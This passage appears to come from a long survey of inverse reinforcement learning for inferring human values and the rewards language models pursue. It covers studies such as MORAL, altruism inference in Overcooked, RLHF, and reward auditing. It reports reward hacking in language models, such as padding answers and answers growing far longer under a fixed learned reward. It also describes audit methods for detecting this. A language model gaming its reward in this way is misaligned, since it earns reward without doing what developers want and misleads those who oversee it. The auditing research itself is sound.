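In another test, REVOIR answered ambiguous questions. When users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, it asked fewer questions and needed less clarification in total, whereas every method compared with it needed more. Letting a language model reason for longer did not have this effect. Above a low level of effort, the models that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested asked very few questions.

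All these experiments used language models to simulate the users. Human judges agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only because it leads to a better one.

An assistant can also avoid inferring goals. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a writing and coding assistant that aims to leave people with as many choices as possible. It fills in text that a language model predicts with high confidence, such as routine code, and stops where the next step becomes uncertain, so the person makes the decisions that depend on what they want. This suits an assistant whose user is present to make those decisions, but a robot alone in a burning room would still have to choose a route itself.

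## Inferring moral values and altruism from choices

The agents in Abel and colleagues' examples learned what is ethical by asking, but other researchers have tried to infer moral values from recorded choices. Most of them split the reward into parts, such as one for the task and one for each value, and estimated how much weight to give each part.

### A Pac-Man that spares ghosts

An early system played the video game Pac-Man, in which the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. According to *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), the player earned 10 points for eating a dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost 500 for running into a ghost. At times the ghosts were "scared", and eating one then earned 200 points, so a program that only maximized its score would eat them.

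In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) wanted their program to play Pac-Man well without eating ghosts. They trained one policy on the score with ordinary reinforcement learning. They trained a second on a reward function for the constraint, which they inferred by running IRL on demonstrations of the behaviour they wanted.

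A third component chose which policy would make each move. This was a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns which of several options works best in each situation. It represented the current situation as a list of numbers and kept a probability distribution over how well each policy would do there. At every step it drew one estimate for each policy at random from that policy's distribution, used the policy with the higher estimate to make the move, and updated the distributions based on the result. It tried to maximise a weighted average of the game score and the learned constraint reward.

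Keeping the policies separate lets an observer see which one is in control at any moment. It also suits demonstrators who know what not to do but play badly. However, demonstrations of the constraint alone do not show how many points a ghost is worth, so the weights in that average have to come from another source.

*Metanormative Theory* reports that the program did well in the game and ate no ghosts. But the researchers had decided that sparing ghosts was ethical, and the program learned to follow that decision. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) later replaced the ban on eating ghosts with a more complex set of rules about "benevolence". The new program played the same way as the earlier one, so neither a person nor an IRL algorithm observing either program could tell which principle it followed.

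### Combining several demonstrators

A second system, MORAL, learns from demonstrators who follow different norms. The 2011 clustering method had to work out which demonstrations shared an aim, whereas MORAL receives them already sorted by demonstrator. Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, designed it to work as follows:

1. Run adversarial IRL on each demonstrator's recordings to get one reward function per demonstrator. If there is also a task with a known reward, add that to the list.
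2. Divide each learned reward function by the total that a policy imitating its demonstrator earns, so that none dominates merely because its numbers are larger.
3. Train the learner on a weighted sum of these rewards.
4. Show a person two recordings of the learner's behaviour and ask which is better.
5. Update the weights and return to step 3.

The update uses Bayes' rule. If r(A) lists the totals that recording A earns under each reward function, and w lists the weights, the probability that the person prefers A to B is

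P(A preferred to B | w) = exp(w · r(A)) / (exp(w · r(A)) + exp(w · r(B)))

Suppose recording A scores 6 for helping people and 1 for the task, while recording B scores 4 and 3. Someone who gives helping a weight of 0.8 and the task 0.2 values A at 5.0 and B at 3.8, and picks A 77% of the time. With the weights reversed, A is worth 2.0 and B 3.2, and the person picks A 23% of the time. If the two sets of weights were equally probable beforehand, one choice of A raises the probability of the first set to 77%. MORAL selects the pair of recordings for which the person's choice is hardest to predict.

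Peschl and colleagues also proved that the learner's best policy minimises the weighted average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the demonstrators' distributions over paths. This holds when every reward function comes from maximum entropy IRL, the weights add up to 1, and the learner gets a bonus for varied behaviour. A higher weight on one demonstrator therefore makes the learner behave more like that demonstrator.

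In the first test, an agent moved around a 6-by-6 grid with six lost people and a fire extinguisher. The known task reward was 0.1 for every step spent at the extinguisher, with nothing for saving people. MORAL learned about helping from 50 demonstrations by a program trained to save as many people as possible. A second program answered MORAL's questions, always preferring the recording with more people saved and using time at the extinguisher to break ties. After 10 questions, the agent consistently saved everyone but spent less time at the extinguisher. After 25, it saved everyone and also came close to the best possible result on the task.

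The positions of the people in the agent's environment were random, but the task never changed. No human supplied a demonstration or an answer. In a second, larger test, an agent had 50 steps to deliver packages, help people and clean tiles without breaking vases. The program that answered the questions chose whichever recording came closer to a desired ratio of deliveries, help and cleaning. If the desired ratio was equal, it would choose a run with one of each over a run with three deliveries, one person helped and three tiles cleaned, although the second run did at least as well on every count and real people would presumably choose it.

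People would have to answer more questions if the list of values were longer. In *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, Cherukuri and Lala (2025) derived a number of comparisons that grows in proportion to the number of objectives and inversely with the square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as many comparisons.

### What a value means and how much it matters

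Each of MORAL's reward functions represents a demonstrator, not a named value such as fairness or safety. An agent may need to identify which part of its reward represents which value to explain its choices or serve someone with different priorities. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) gave each named value its own reward function and divided the learning into two tasks.

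The first task, value grounding, is to learn what a value means in a particular setting. For a driver, sustainability might mean using little fuel. The second is to learn a person's value system, or how that person trades values off against one another. The researchers assumed that everyone in a society shares the same grounding but has their own value system, represented as a list of non-negative weights.

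In their example, a driver can go through the city centre or take the highway.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total if efficiency counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver takes the highway, even though efficiency has twice the weight of sustainability and the city centre route is more efficient. The highway saves enough fuel to make up for the lost time.

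Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warned that such weights depend on the units of measurement. If we measured fuel in units twice as large, the sustainability figures would become −1.0 and −0.6. The same weights would then give totals of −4.6 for the city centre and −4.8 for the highway, so the driver would choose the city centre. Saying that someone cares twice as much about one value as another therefore means little until the groundings are fixed.

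For this reason the first task needs more than demonstrations. If experts in efficiency always choose route a over b and c, their choices do not reveal how b compares with c, or how much better a is. The method instead asks experts to compare pairs of trajectories, one value at a time, and to say how strongly each comparison favours one side. The answer y lies between 0 and 1:

y = exp(A(τ)) / (exp(A(τ)) + exp(A(τ′)))

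Here A(τ) measures how well trajectory τ serves the value. The two routes differ by 0.3 in efficiency, which gives y = 0.57 in favour of the city centre, and by 0.8 in sustainability, which gives y = 0.31. A neural network assigns a reward to each action in each state, adds up the rewards along a trajectory, and adjusts them until its predictions match the experts' answers.

Each y gives the exact difference between two trajectories' scores. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues proved that if a chain of comparisons links all the trajectories, a perfectly trained network therefore gives each one its true score plus the same constant, which does not affect any choice. But people usually cannot state y to two decimal places. The paper suggests having them rate each trajectory on a scale and calculating y from the ratings, though the inferred differences then depend on the scale chosen.

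The second task uses maximum entropy IRL, as in the taxi study, with the learned value rewards as the features. The algorithm only has to learn one weight per value.

### Firefighters and Shanghai roads

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested both steps in two simulations. All the demonstrators were simulated agents that acted on known weights, and the expert comparisons came from the true reward functions. In the second step, the algorithm received the exact probability of every action the agent might take, which is like having unlimited demonstrations.

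The first simulation modelled a fire in a tall building, with 1,200 possible states. Its two values were professionalism, which favours careful practice such as preparing equipment first, and proximity, which favours saving people at once despite the danger. The network learned a reward for each value from 10,000 comparisons. The researchers then combined the two rewards with various weights and tested the network on 1,000 random pairs of trajectories. It picked the better trajectory at least 98.7% of the time on average.

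For six agents, ranging from one that cared only about proximity to one that cared only about professionalism, every inferred weight was within 0.002 of the true value. With these weights, the learned rewards ranked more than 99% of random pairs correctly.

The second simulation used part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 road segments and three values: sustainability (low fuel use), comfort (which was lower on faster roads) and efficiency (short travel time). The neural network learned the values' meanings perfectly, but the task was easy because its only inputs were fuel use, discomfort and travel time. To learn what sustainability meant, it only had to pick out fuel use.

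The algorithm also reproduced every simulated driver's routes perfectly, but it often inferred the wrong weights. The table shows four of the ten cases. It lists the weights for sustainability, comfort and efficiency, in that order, and the share of random pairs of trips that the inferred value system ranked correctly.

| True weights | Inferred weights | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 99.8% |
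| 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 0.41, 0.02, 0.57 | 98.1% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |

The driver in the last row did not care about sustainability at all, but the algorithm inferred a weight of 0.15 for it. Roads that save time in this network also tend to save fuel, so several sets of weights lead to the same routes. As long as that remains true, the error does not affect the predicted routes. If the city opened a fast road on which cars burned much more fuel, the inferred weights could wrongly predict that this driver would avoid it.

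The random pairs included poor trips that no demonstrator would take, so they tested more than imitation. But they came from the same building and the same map as the demonstrations, and neither simulation tested the learned values in a new place.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledged that people may not share one grounding. For example, one person may understand fairness as balanced give and take, and another as an equal division of work. Their model also assumes that people consider their other needs and goals only to break ties between options that serve their values equally well, which does not easily fit a driver who is late for work.

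In both simulations, the designers also chose the list of values. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, pointed out that programmers usually choose the numbers too, and gave the 2016 paper by Abel and colleagues as an example. They cited studies in which the penalty for a self-driving car's collision ranged from −10 to −1,000. They propose taking the numbers from mathematical models that specialists already use, such as an ecological predator-prey model for a drone that should not disturb wildlife.

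This still leaves moral choices to the designer. For a drone delivering emergency aid, Rigley and colleagues measured each area's need by multiplying predicted deaths, people affected and economic damage. They treated the three as equally important, so doubling predicted damage raises an area's need as much as doubling predicted deaths.

### Separating altruism from self-interest

Altruism seems easier to define than fairness or professionalism, because it can refer to whatever other people want. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, used a definition that the psychologist Jack Sawyer proposed in 1966, the weight a person puts on others' welfare relative to their own. In a group of n agents, agent i maximises

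Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ/(n − 1) · Σ rₖ

where rᵢ is what the agent wants for itself, its intrinsic reward, and the sum runs over the other members of the group. The altruism level λ is 0 for someone who ignores others and 1 for someone who values their average welfare as much as their own. It is negative for someone who wants to harm them.

Altruism is difficult to infer because the same action can have an altruistic or a selfish motive. Suppose a chef can either cook a soup, which is worth 1 to the chef, or pass ingredients to a colleague, to whom they are worth 4. If the chef weights the colleague's reward by λ = 0.5, passing the ingredients is worth 2 to the chef, so the chef passes them. A selfish chef who enjoys passing ingredients, and values doing so at 2, would make the same choice.

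Pairing the chef with a different colleague can reveal the motive. If the ingredients are worth only 1 to the new colleague, helping is worth only 0.5 to the altruistic chef, who now cooks instead. The selfish chef's enjoyment has not changed, so that chef still passes the ingredients.

Villin and Dimitrakakis proved a general version of this. The demonstrations determine every agent's altruism level exactly, and its intrinsic reward up to a constant, if each agent appears in two groups where the other members' behaviour changes the consequences of its actions in sufficiently different ways. When agents work in pairs, three agents and three pairings can be enough. The other members must also have something to gain or lose from the agent's actions, since otherwise an altruist and an egoist would act alike.

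The proof assumes that the agents know what the others want and are equally altruistic towards everyone. A single λ therefore can't describe a parent who would do far more for their child than for a stranger. The proof also assumes that the agents are in an equilibrium, where each makes Boltzmann-rational choices given how the others behave, and that the observer knows β.

To infer both quantities from a limited number of demonstrations, Villin and Dimitrakakis developed two Bayesian methods. The first extends Bayesian IRL by computing the equilibrium for each candidate set of rewards and altruism levels, and then the probability of the recorded actions. Computing equilibria is slow, so the second method starts from the behaviour instead. It draws plausible policies from the demonstrations and judges each candidate by how far those policies are from what it would predict:

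P(R | π) ∝ P(R) · exp(−c · Δ)

The gap Δ compares each agent's policy π with the Boltzmann response to the other agents' policies, and is zero at an equilibrium. The constant c sets how much a gap counts against a candidate. Agents therefore need not have reached an equilibrium, but the Boltzmann formula still defines what counts as a mistake. Villin and Dimitrakakis noted that it is unclear whether such gaps describe human irrationality.

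### Simulated games and hostile chefs

They first tested the methods on random three-player games with 512 states, using four simulated agents who played in all four possible groups of three. They measured errors on a scale where 1 is as bad as random guessing. The second method's error for altruism was 0.024 with demonstrations from all four groups and 0.352 with the same number of demonstrations from only one. Its error for intrinsic rewards was about one-seventh as large with all four groups. The first method gained less from the extra groups, since its altruism error was already 0.059 with one group and fell to 0.040 with all four.

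The next test used a simplified version of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking video game. Three simulated chefs worked in pairs. One wanted to deliver soups, one to cook them, and one to do both. All had altruism levels between −0.25 and 0, so they were indifferent or slightly hostile to each other. After inferring what the chefs wanted, the researchers replaced one of them with an AI partner and varied its altruism from hostile to generous. They then compared how well the remaining chef did with this partner and with one given the true rewards.

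| Method | Error in altruism | Error in intrinsic rewards | Error in the chef's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second Bayesian method, all three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Second Bayesian method, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| Earlier method (MAMQL), one pair | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |
| Direct imitation | – | – | 0.548 |

With the earlier method, making the partner more altruistic did not help the chef and sometimes left the chef worse off, because the partner was trying to give the chef something the chef did not want. The Bayesian method learned to help from demonstrations in which nobody helped. The experiment therefore tested the method in a new situation, although the kitchen stayed the same.

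The altruism levels may be less accurate than the table suggests. The method considered levels from −5 to 5. If random guessing means picking any level in that range, an error of 0.008 corresponds to a typical mistake of about 0.26, which is as wide as the whole range the chefs' levels came from. The estimates could then show that all three chefs were close to selfish, but not which was the most hostile. This did not affect the AI partner, which used only the chefs' intrinsic rewards and an altruism level that the researchers set.

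### Altruism in two groups of people

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, a University of Washington study, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 300 adults in the United States as demonstrators to play another version of Overcooked. Of these, 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. The researchers expected Latino participants to share more because earlier research had described Latino culture in the United States as more focused on the group.

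Participants played a cooking game alongside another chef, which they thought was a person but was controlled by a program. The two chefs worked in separate halves of a kitchen and scored 10 points for each onion soup they delivered. In the first of three 60-second rounds, the onions were close to the stove in the participant's half. The other chef had to walk further, and asked for help whenever it passed a bridge between the halves empty-handed. Participants could leave an onion on the bridge, but this took time they could have spent on their own soups.

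Latino participants shared 0.24 onions per soup in the first round, and White participants shared 0.14. The difference was statistically significant but less than half a standard deviation, so the groups overlapped a great deal. They also differed in other ways. Women made up 78% of the White participants and 52% of the Latino participants, and Oliveira and colleagues noted that gender also influenced behaviour in the game. An algorithm that learns from each group's average learns the combined effect of all these differences.

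Sharing also depended on recent experience. In the second round, participants moved to the harder half, where the program helped a randomly chosen group of them, half of the total. When participants returned to the easier half, those it had helped shared significantly more than before, while the others hardly changed. One minute of help was therefore enough to change the behaviour from which the algorithm would infer a cultural value.

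For the IRL step, the researchers cut the first round into 2,958 short recordings, each starting when a participant picked up an onion and ending when they put it in their own pot or on the bridge. Only 476 ended with the onion on the bridge. The researchers used maximum entropy IRL to train a neural network separately for each group. The network computed the reward from hand-chosen features, such as the chef's position, whether there was an onion on the bridge and whether the other chef was holding one. With the reward for onions in one's own pot scaled to 1, the reward for the other chef having an onion was 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group.

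These numbers may not measure concern for the other chef. Every participant faced the same program in the first round, so the recordings have the weakness that Villin and Dimitrakakis described. Someone who shared an onion may have cared about the other chef, liked answering requests, or cared little about the score. All participants received the same payment however many soups they delivered, so generosity lowered their score but not their pay.

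Oliveira and colleagues first tested the learned rewards in new situations by changing the kitchen's layout six times to make sharing easier or harder. In all six layouts, the reward function learned from Latino participants still favoured sharing over cooking more strongly than the one learned from White participants did.

The other test was a game about money. An AI agent starts with 5 units and another agent with 2, and each loses 1 or 2 units at every step to random expenses. The AI agent's income roughly covers its expenses, but the other agent's falls far short. At each step the AI agent can keep its money or donate 1 unit. It gets a reward of 1 for having money, a penalty if it runs out, and a further reward if the other agent has money. This last reward was carried over from the kitchen, and was 0.27 for the agent trained on Latino participants and 0.08 for the one trained on White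 participants.

The agent with the higher value donated more often. Both tended to give more when they had plenty and the other agent had run out, which nobody had programmed directly. But the researchers decided by hand to treat an onion in an agent's own pot as that agent having money, and an onion in the other chef's hands as the other agent having money. After that, the two agents differed only in how much they valued the other's having money, so it is not surprising that the one with the higher value donated more often.

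Rajesh Rao, one of the researchers, expects the approach to scale with more data from each culture. Rao told the University of Washington (2025) that a company could then adjust a model to a culture's values before using it there. The donation game does not yet support this, because no people played it. Latino participants might not donate more than White ones, and Oliveira and colleagues suggested checking whether they do. As an example of how much the setting can matter, they noted that Maasai men in East Africa played a standard economic trust game differently when it was presented as part of a local gift-giving tradition.

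## Inferring rewards from the text of people and language models

In the kitchen and the money game, every choice was between a few actions that researchers had listed in advance. Writing is also a series of choices, and people have produced far more of it than any experiment could record. Researchers have applied IRL to text to infer people's preferences from the answers they write or choose. They have also used it to infer what a language model pursues after training, by finding the reward function that best explains its answers.

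### An answer as a demonstration

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes this as an MDP. The state is the text so far, including the question, and the action is the next token. If the text is "The color of the sky" and the model picks "is", the next state is the same text with "is" added. The transitions are certain and known in advance, which removes one of the usual difficulties of IRL, and only the reward function is missing.

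Developers often train a language model on example answers by making each token more probable, given the text before it. This method, supervised fine-tuning, is a form of imitation learning because it copies the examples without inferring a reward. The model has the same weakness as a robot that copies demonstrations, because one odd word can lead it into a passage unlike any example, where further mistakes are more likely.

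Sun and van der Schaar cite a 2011 result by Stéphane Ross and colleagues on how fast such mistakes add up. If a learner errs with probability ε in the states the demonstrator visits, its expected number of mistakes over T steps can grow in proportion to T²ε. If the learner can also ask the demonstrator what to do in the states it reaches itself, the number grows only in proportion to Tε. For an error rate of 0.1% and an answer of 100 tokens, T²ε is 10 and Tε is 0.1.

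*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives the quadratic growth as a reason to prefer IRL to imitation. However, IRL scores the learner's own text with the inferred reward instead of asking the demonstrator, so it corrects mistakes only as well as that reward detects them.

A reward function can also score answers that nobody has demonstrated. A developer can have the model write 16 answers and keep the one with the highest score, or use the scores to train the model on questions that have no example answers.

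### Rewards inferred from written answers

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to move gradually from fine-tuning to IRL. They adapted IQ-Learn, the imitation method that learns a single set of Q-values, so that training minimises

−log π(a | s) + λ · (V(s) + log π(a | s) − γ · V(s′))²

for each token a in the examples. The first term is ordinary fine-tuning. The expression in brackets is the reward that the soft Bellman equation implies for the token, so the second term penalises large rewards. It also ties the probability of each token to the value of the text that the token leads to, which fine-tuning ignores. Setting λ to zero gives fine-tuning again.

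They tested models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. On English-to-German translation, fine-tuning scored 32.3 on BLEU, which measures how many short sequences of words a translation shares with a human one. IRL scored 34.6 with the λ that did best on separate data. IRL also did somewhat better on summaries and school mathematics, and its answers were more varied.

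Letting the learner practise on its own text helped only a little. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggested that this was because a language model cannot delete a token, whereas a robot can often go back after a wrong turn. In a small artificial problem, practice raised the success rate by over 11% when the agent could return after a wrong move, and made little difference when it could not. A model that reasons at length before it answers can at least write a correction, so the comparison with robots fits short answers best.

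They then tested whether the inferred reward was useful by comparing each answer's total reward with its score on the task. The rank correlation was 0.64 for summaries, 0.43 for translations and 0.17 for mathematics, whereas rewards taken from a fine-tuned model had correlations close to zero. The scores for summaries and translations count words shared with a reference text, while the mathematics score depends only on the final number. The reward was therefore more informative when answers were scored on their resemblance to a reference, and this falls short of showing what the writers valued.

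Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, inferred a reward that people can inspect. Their method, PARED, describes each answer by eight features: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, the mix of topics, and the length. A simple classifier uses these features to learn to tell the demonstrations from the model's own answers, and the reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that an answer is a demonstration.

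They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 4,000 demonstrations, half written for adults and half for children. A separate language model then compared the trained model's answers to new questions with those of the original model. The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained model won, excluding ties.

| Training | Comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrations | 79.0% |
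| Inferred reward alone | 72.1% |
| Copying, then the inferred reward | 85.8% |
| Copying, then maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 73.8% |

Combining the inferred reward with copying worked better than copying alone, but the inferred reward did not replace copying. The last row suggests that the demonstrations contained information about how to combine the features. That result did not hold for a second model, with 4 billion parameters. On that model, maximising the two scores won 75.9% of comparisons, while the inferred reward won 61.8%.

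PARED normally refits the classifier as the model changes. When the researchers kept the classifier fixed, the model learned to write longer answers, because the classifier had rated these as more like demonstrations. The average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. Refitting kept answers at about 648 tokens. The fixed classifier rated the model's answers as more like demonstrations than the demonstrations themselves, but the share of comparisons the model won fell to 58.1%. A reward that separates good answers from bad ones at the start of training can fail once a model is trained to maximise it.

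Although the paper's title implies human demonstrators, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, and another AI model judged the results. The experiment shows that a small model can learn from a stronger model's text through an inferred reward, but not how well the method would recover human values.

*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) sets up a similar contest for reasoning problems. A model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a critic, which also reasons, tries to tell that answer from an expert's. The method suits questions that experts have answered but for which no program can check new answers.

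### Choosing between two answers

Most developers who want a reward function for a chatbot ask people to compare answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A network then learns to assign a reward r to each answer, usually with a model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

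This is the Boltzmann formula with two options, β set to 1, and the reward for a whole answer in place of the Q-value. MORAL used the same formula for choices between two recordings of behaviour. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, as in maximum likelihood IRL.

Suppose people prefer answer A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. The gaps in reward are then 1 and 2, so A's reward is 3 higher than C's. The model predicts that people would prefer A to C 95% of the time, even though nobody has compared them.

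Sun and van der Schaar count RLHF as a kind of IRL because it infers a reward from what people do. Wulfmeier and colleagues distinguish the two because comparisons provide different evidence from demonstrations. Someone who writes an answer has chosen it over every other text they could have written. To use that fact fully, a learner needs the total weight of all possible answers, which is the sum that made maximum entropy IRL hard to compute. For a comparison, the sum has only two terms, one for each option.

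Comparisons are also easier to collect. Sun and van der Schaar point out that people are often better at recognising a good answer than at writing one, so a model trained on comparisons can learn to write better than the people who made the comparisons. But a comparison covers only the answers being compared. If both are poor, it shows which is better but gives little idea of what a good answer would look like, whereas a demonstration provides one. Comparisons also record what people approve of when asked, which may differ from how they behave.

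The formula can't distinguish a firm disagreement about values within a group from one person's inconsistency. If 70% of people always prefer A and 30% always prefer B, the fitted gap in reward is 0.85. The gap is the same for a single person who slightly prefers A and picks it 70% of the time. A model trained to maximise the fitted reward favours the majority's answer. Sun and van der Schaar describe several remedies, including methods that learn a separate reward for each user or split the reward into parts that different people can weight differently.

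Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model without a separate reward network. It makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones, and the reward is implicit in these probabilities. Wiliński and colleagues applied DPO to their demonstrations by treating each one as preferred to an answer from the model. A model trained by copying and then DPO won 82.0% of comparisons with the original model, compared with 85.8% for PARED.

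### What a trained model is pursuing

Nobody knows the true reward function of a person who writes an answer, so researchers cannot check directly whether they have inferred it. But they can train a language model on a reward they know and see whether IRL recovers that reward from the model's answers. The evidence for using IRL on language models is therefore stronger than for using it on people's text, though it comes mainly from small models. The two studies described next used models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models have.

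There is also a theoretical reason to expect IRL to work better here than on people. RLHF usually maximises the reward R minus a penalty, of strength c, for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour. The best policy for this objective is

P_tuned(y | x) = P_base(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/c) / Z(x)

where x is the question, y the answer, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If training comes close to this optimum, the Boltzmann formula describes the model by design, whereas for people it is only an assumption. Suppose training triples the probability of one answer and halves that of another to the same question. The gap between their rewards is then c · log 6, or 1.79c. This measures only what the training changed. Any tendency that the model already had is in P_base, and the inferred reward leaves it out.

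Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. A toxicity classifier provided the true reward. They then looked for a reward function that scored the trained model's non-toxic answers above the original model's toxic ones by as wide a margin as possible. The inferred rewards separated toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84% and 89% accuracy.

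This was slightly better than the result with the true reward, so the inferred reward was not a copy of the true one. The task was also easier than a real audit would be, because the researchers had sorted the answers by toxicity before IRL began. The method therefore did not have to identify toxicity as the relevant feature.

As a further test, they retrained the earlier models on the inferred rewards. The table gives the probability of a toxic continuation on a standard set of prompts.

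| Model | Before toxicity training | After training on the true reward | After training on the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

The result for the smaller model is encouraging. For the larger one, the true reward had hardly any effect, so matching it says little.

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) inferred a posterior over reward functions instead of a single reward function. They assumed the reward is a weighted sum of features taken from the model's internal representation of the text. The prior on the weights is a Gaussian centred on zero, and the likelihood is the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to pairs of answers from the model before and after training. As in AVRIL, they approximated the posterior with a simple distribution.

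The method treats the trained model's answer as the preferred one without having a person compare the two, so when both answers are harmless, the assumed preference is mostly noise. For toxicity, the inferred reward ranked the trained model's answer higher in 75% of pairs with a model of 1 billion parameters and in 77% with one of 8 billion. When the true reward measured helpfulness, the figure was 73% for both models.

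Bou and colleagues processed the pairs in five rounds, using the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. They then trained the 1-billion-parameter model on the mean reward from each round. Training on the first round's reward produced meaningless fragments such as "Edit. And", which contained no toxic words. Training on rewards from later rounds produced readable text and reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward did. The first reward had seemed a plausible description of the model's behaviour, and its defect appeared only when a model was trained to maximise it.

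They also reported that five rounds gave a far narrower posterior than one round, with about the same accuracy, and took this as evidence that the rounds reduce ambiguity. But exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data are processed all at once or in rounds. If both versions used the same pairs, the extra narrowness came from the approximation, not the data.

The posterior was more clearly useful in another test, in which the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts. Its uncertainty about an answer's reward distinguished the altered prompts from the others with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An ordinary toxicity classifier scored below 0.6. An auditor could use this uncertainty to find the kinds of text on which the inferred reward is unreliable.

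Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, worked from the formula for the best policy. They mixed one answer from the trained model with several from the earlier model and taught a network to pick out the trained model's answer:

P(answer i came from the trained model) = exp(R(yᵢ)) / Σ exp(R(yⱼ))

The sum runs over the answers in the mix. Z(x) and the earlier model's probabilities cancel out, which avoids summing over all possible answers. The inferred rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.89 or higher. The researchers then trained new models on the inferred rewards, and these models won between 48% and 52% of comparisons with the models they were meant to reproduce.

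Beigi and colleagues then used the inferred reward to look for reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its developers wanted, for example by padding its answers. They split the reward into many small features and identified those that contributed unusually heavily to it in known examples of hacking. More than 90% of the answers these features flagged were real cases of hacking. The method needs examples to start with, so it is better suited to tracing known faults than finding new ones.

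*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents a method for finding unknown faults. A language model reads answers from successive stages of training and proposes, in ordinary words, what is changing. The method keeps the proposals that best account for the part of the reward not yet explained. The resulting lists captured over 90% of the behaviour of popular reward models. In a test on safety training, the method found that the model being trained was becoming more willing to discuss illegal acts, which other methods rarely detected. The method requires the reward signal, so it can explain a reward that developers already have but cannot infer a hidden one.

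The other three methods don't need the reward signal, but they need answers from the model as it was before the training in question. A company can supply these for its own models, but an outside auditor may have access only to the final model.

All these methods also assume that a reward function is a sensible description of a language model. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested a related assumption and found that it is useful to describe highly capable models as holding beliefs. Inferred beliefs were generally better at predicting the answers of more capable models. But IRL also needs models to have consistent goals, and a model with consistent beliefs could still pursue different things in different conversations. The toxicity experiments were too narrow to show whether models do this, since Bou and colleagues, for example, used continuations of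 about 20 tokens.

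## What demonstrations leave undetermined

Demonstrations may not single out one reward function, even with unlimited data from a demonstrator who has one consistent goal and follows the Boltzmann formula exactly. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data would single it out. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves the demonstrator's behavior unchanged, so a learner that doesn't know β can't determine the scale of the rewards. Another ambiguity remains even when the learner knows β, because a Q-value combines an action's immediate reward with the rewards it leads to later.

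### Two reward functions with the same choices

Suppose a person is either at home or at the beach, and chooses each hour whether to stay or travel to the other place. Travelling to the beach has a reward of −1, staying there has a reward of 2, and the other choices have a reward of 0. With γ at 0.5, staying at the beach forever is worth 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4, so travelling there from home is worth −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1. The table compares these rewards with a very different set.

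| Choice | True reward | Q-value | Alternative reward | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At home, stay | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| At home, set off for the beach | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| At the beach, stay | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| At the beach, go home | 0 | 0.5 | −4 | −3.5 |

Under the alternative rewards, the person enjoys setting off, hates leaving the beach and gets nothing from being there. But the Q-values of the two actions differ by the same amount under both sets of rewards, 0.5 at home and 3.5 at the beach. So at β = 1, the person sets off from home 62% of the time and stays at the beach 97% of the time under either set.

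The alternative comes from potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. One picks any number h(s) for each state and changes the rewards to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · h(s′) − h(s)

In the example, h is 0 at home and 4 at the beach. To see why the choices stay the same, guess that the new Q-values are Q(s, a) − h(s) and put them into the Bellman equation:

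r′(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max [Q(s′, a′) − h(s′)]

= r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′) − h(s)
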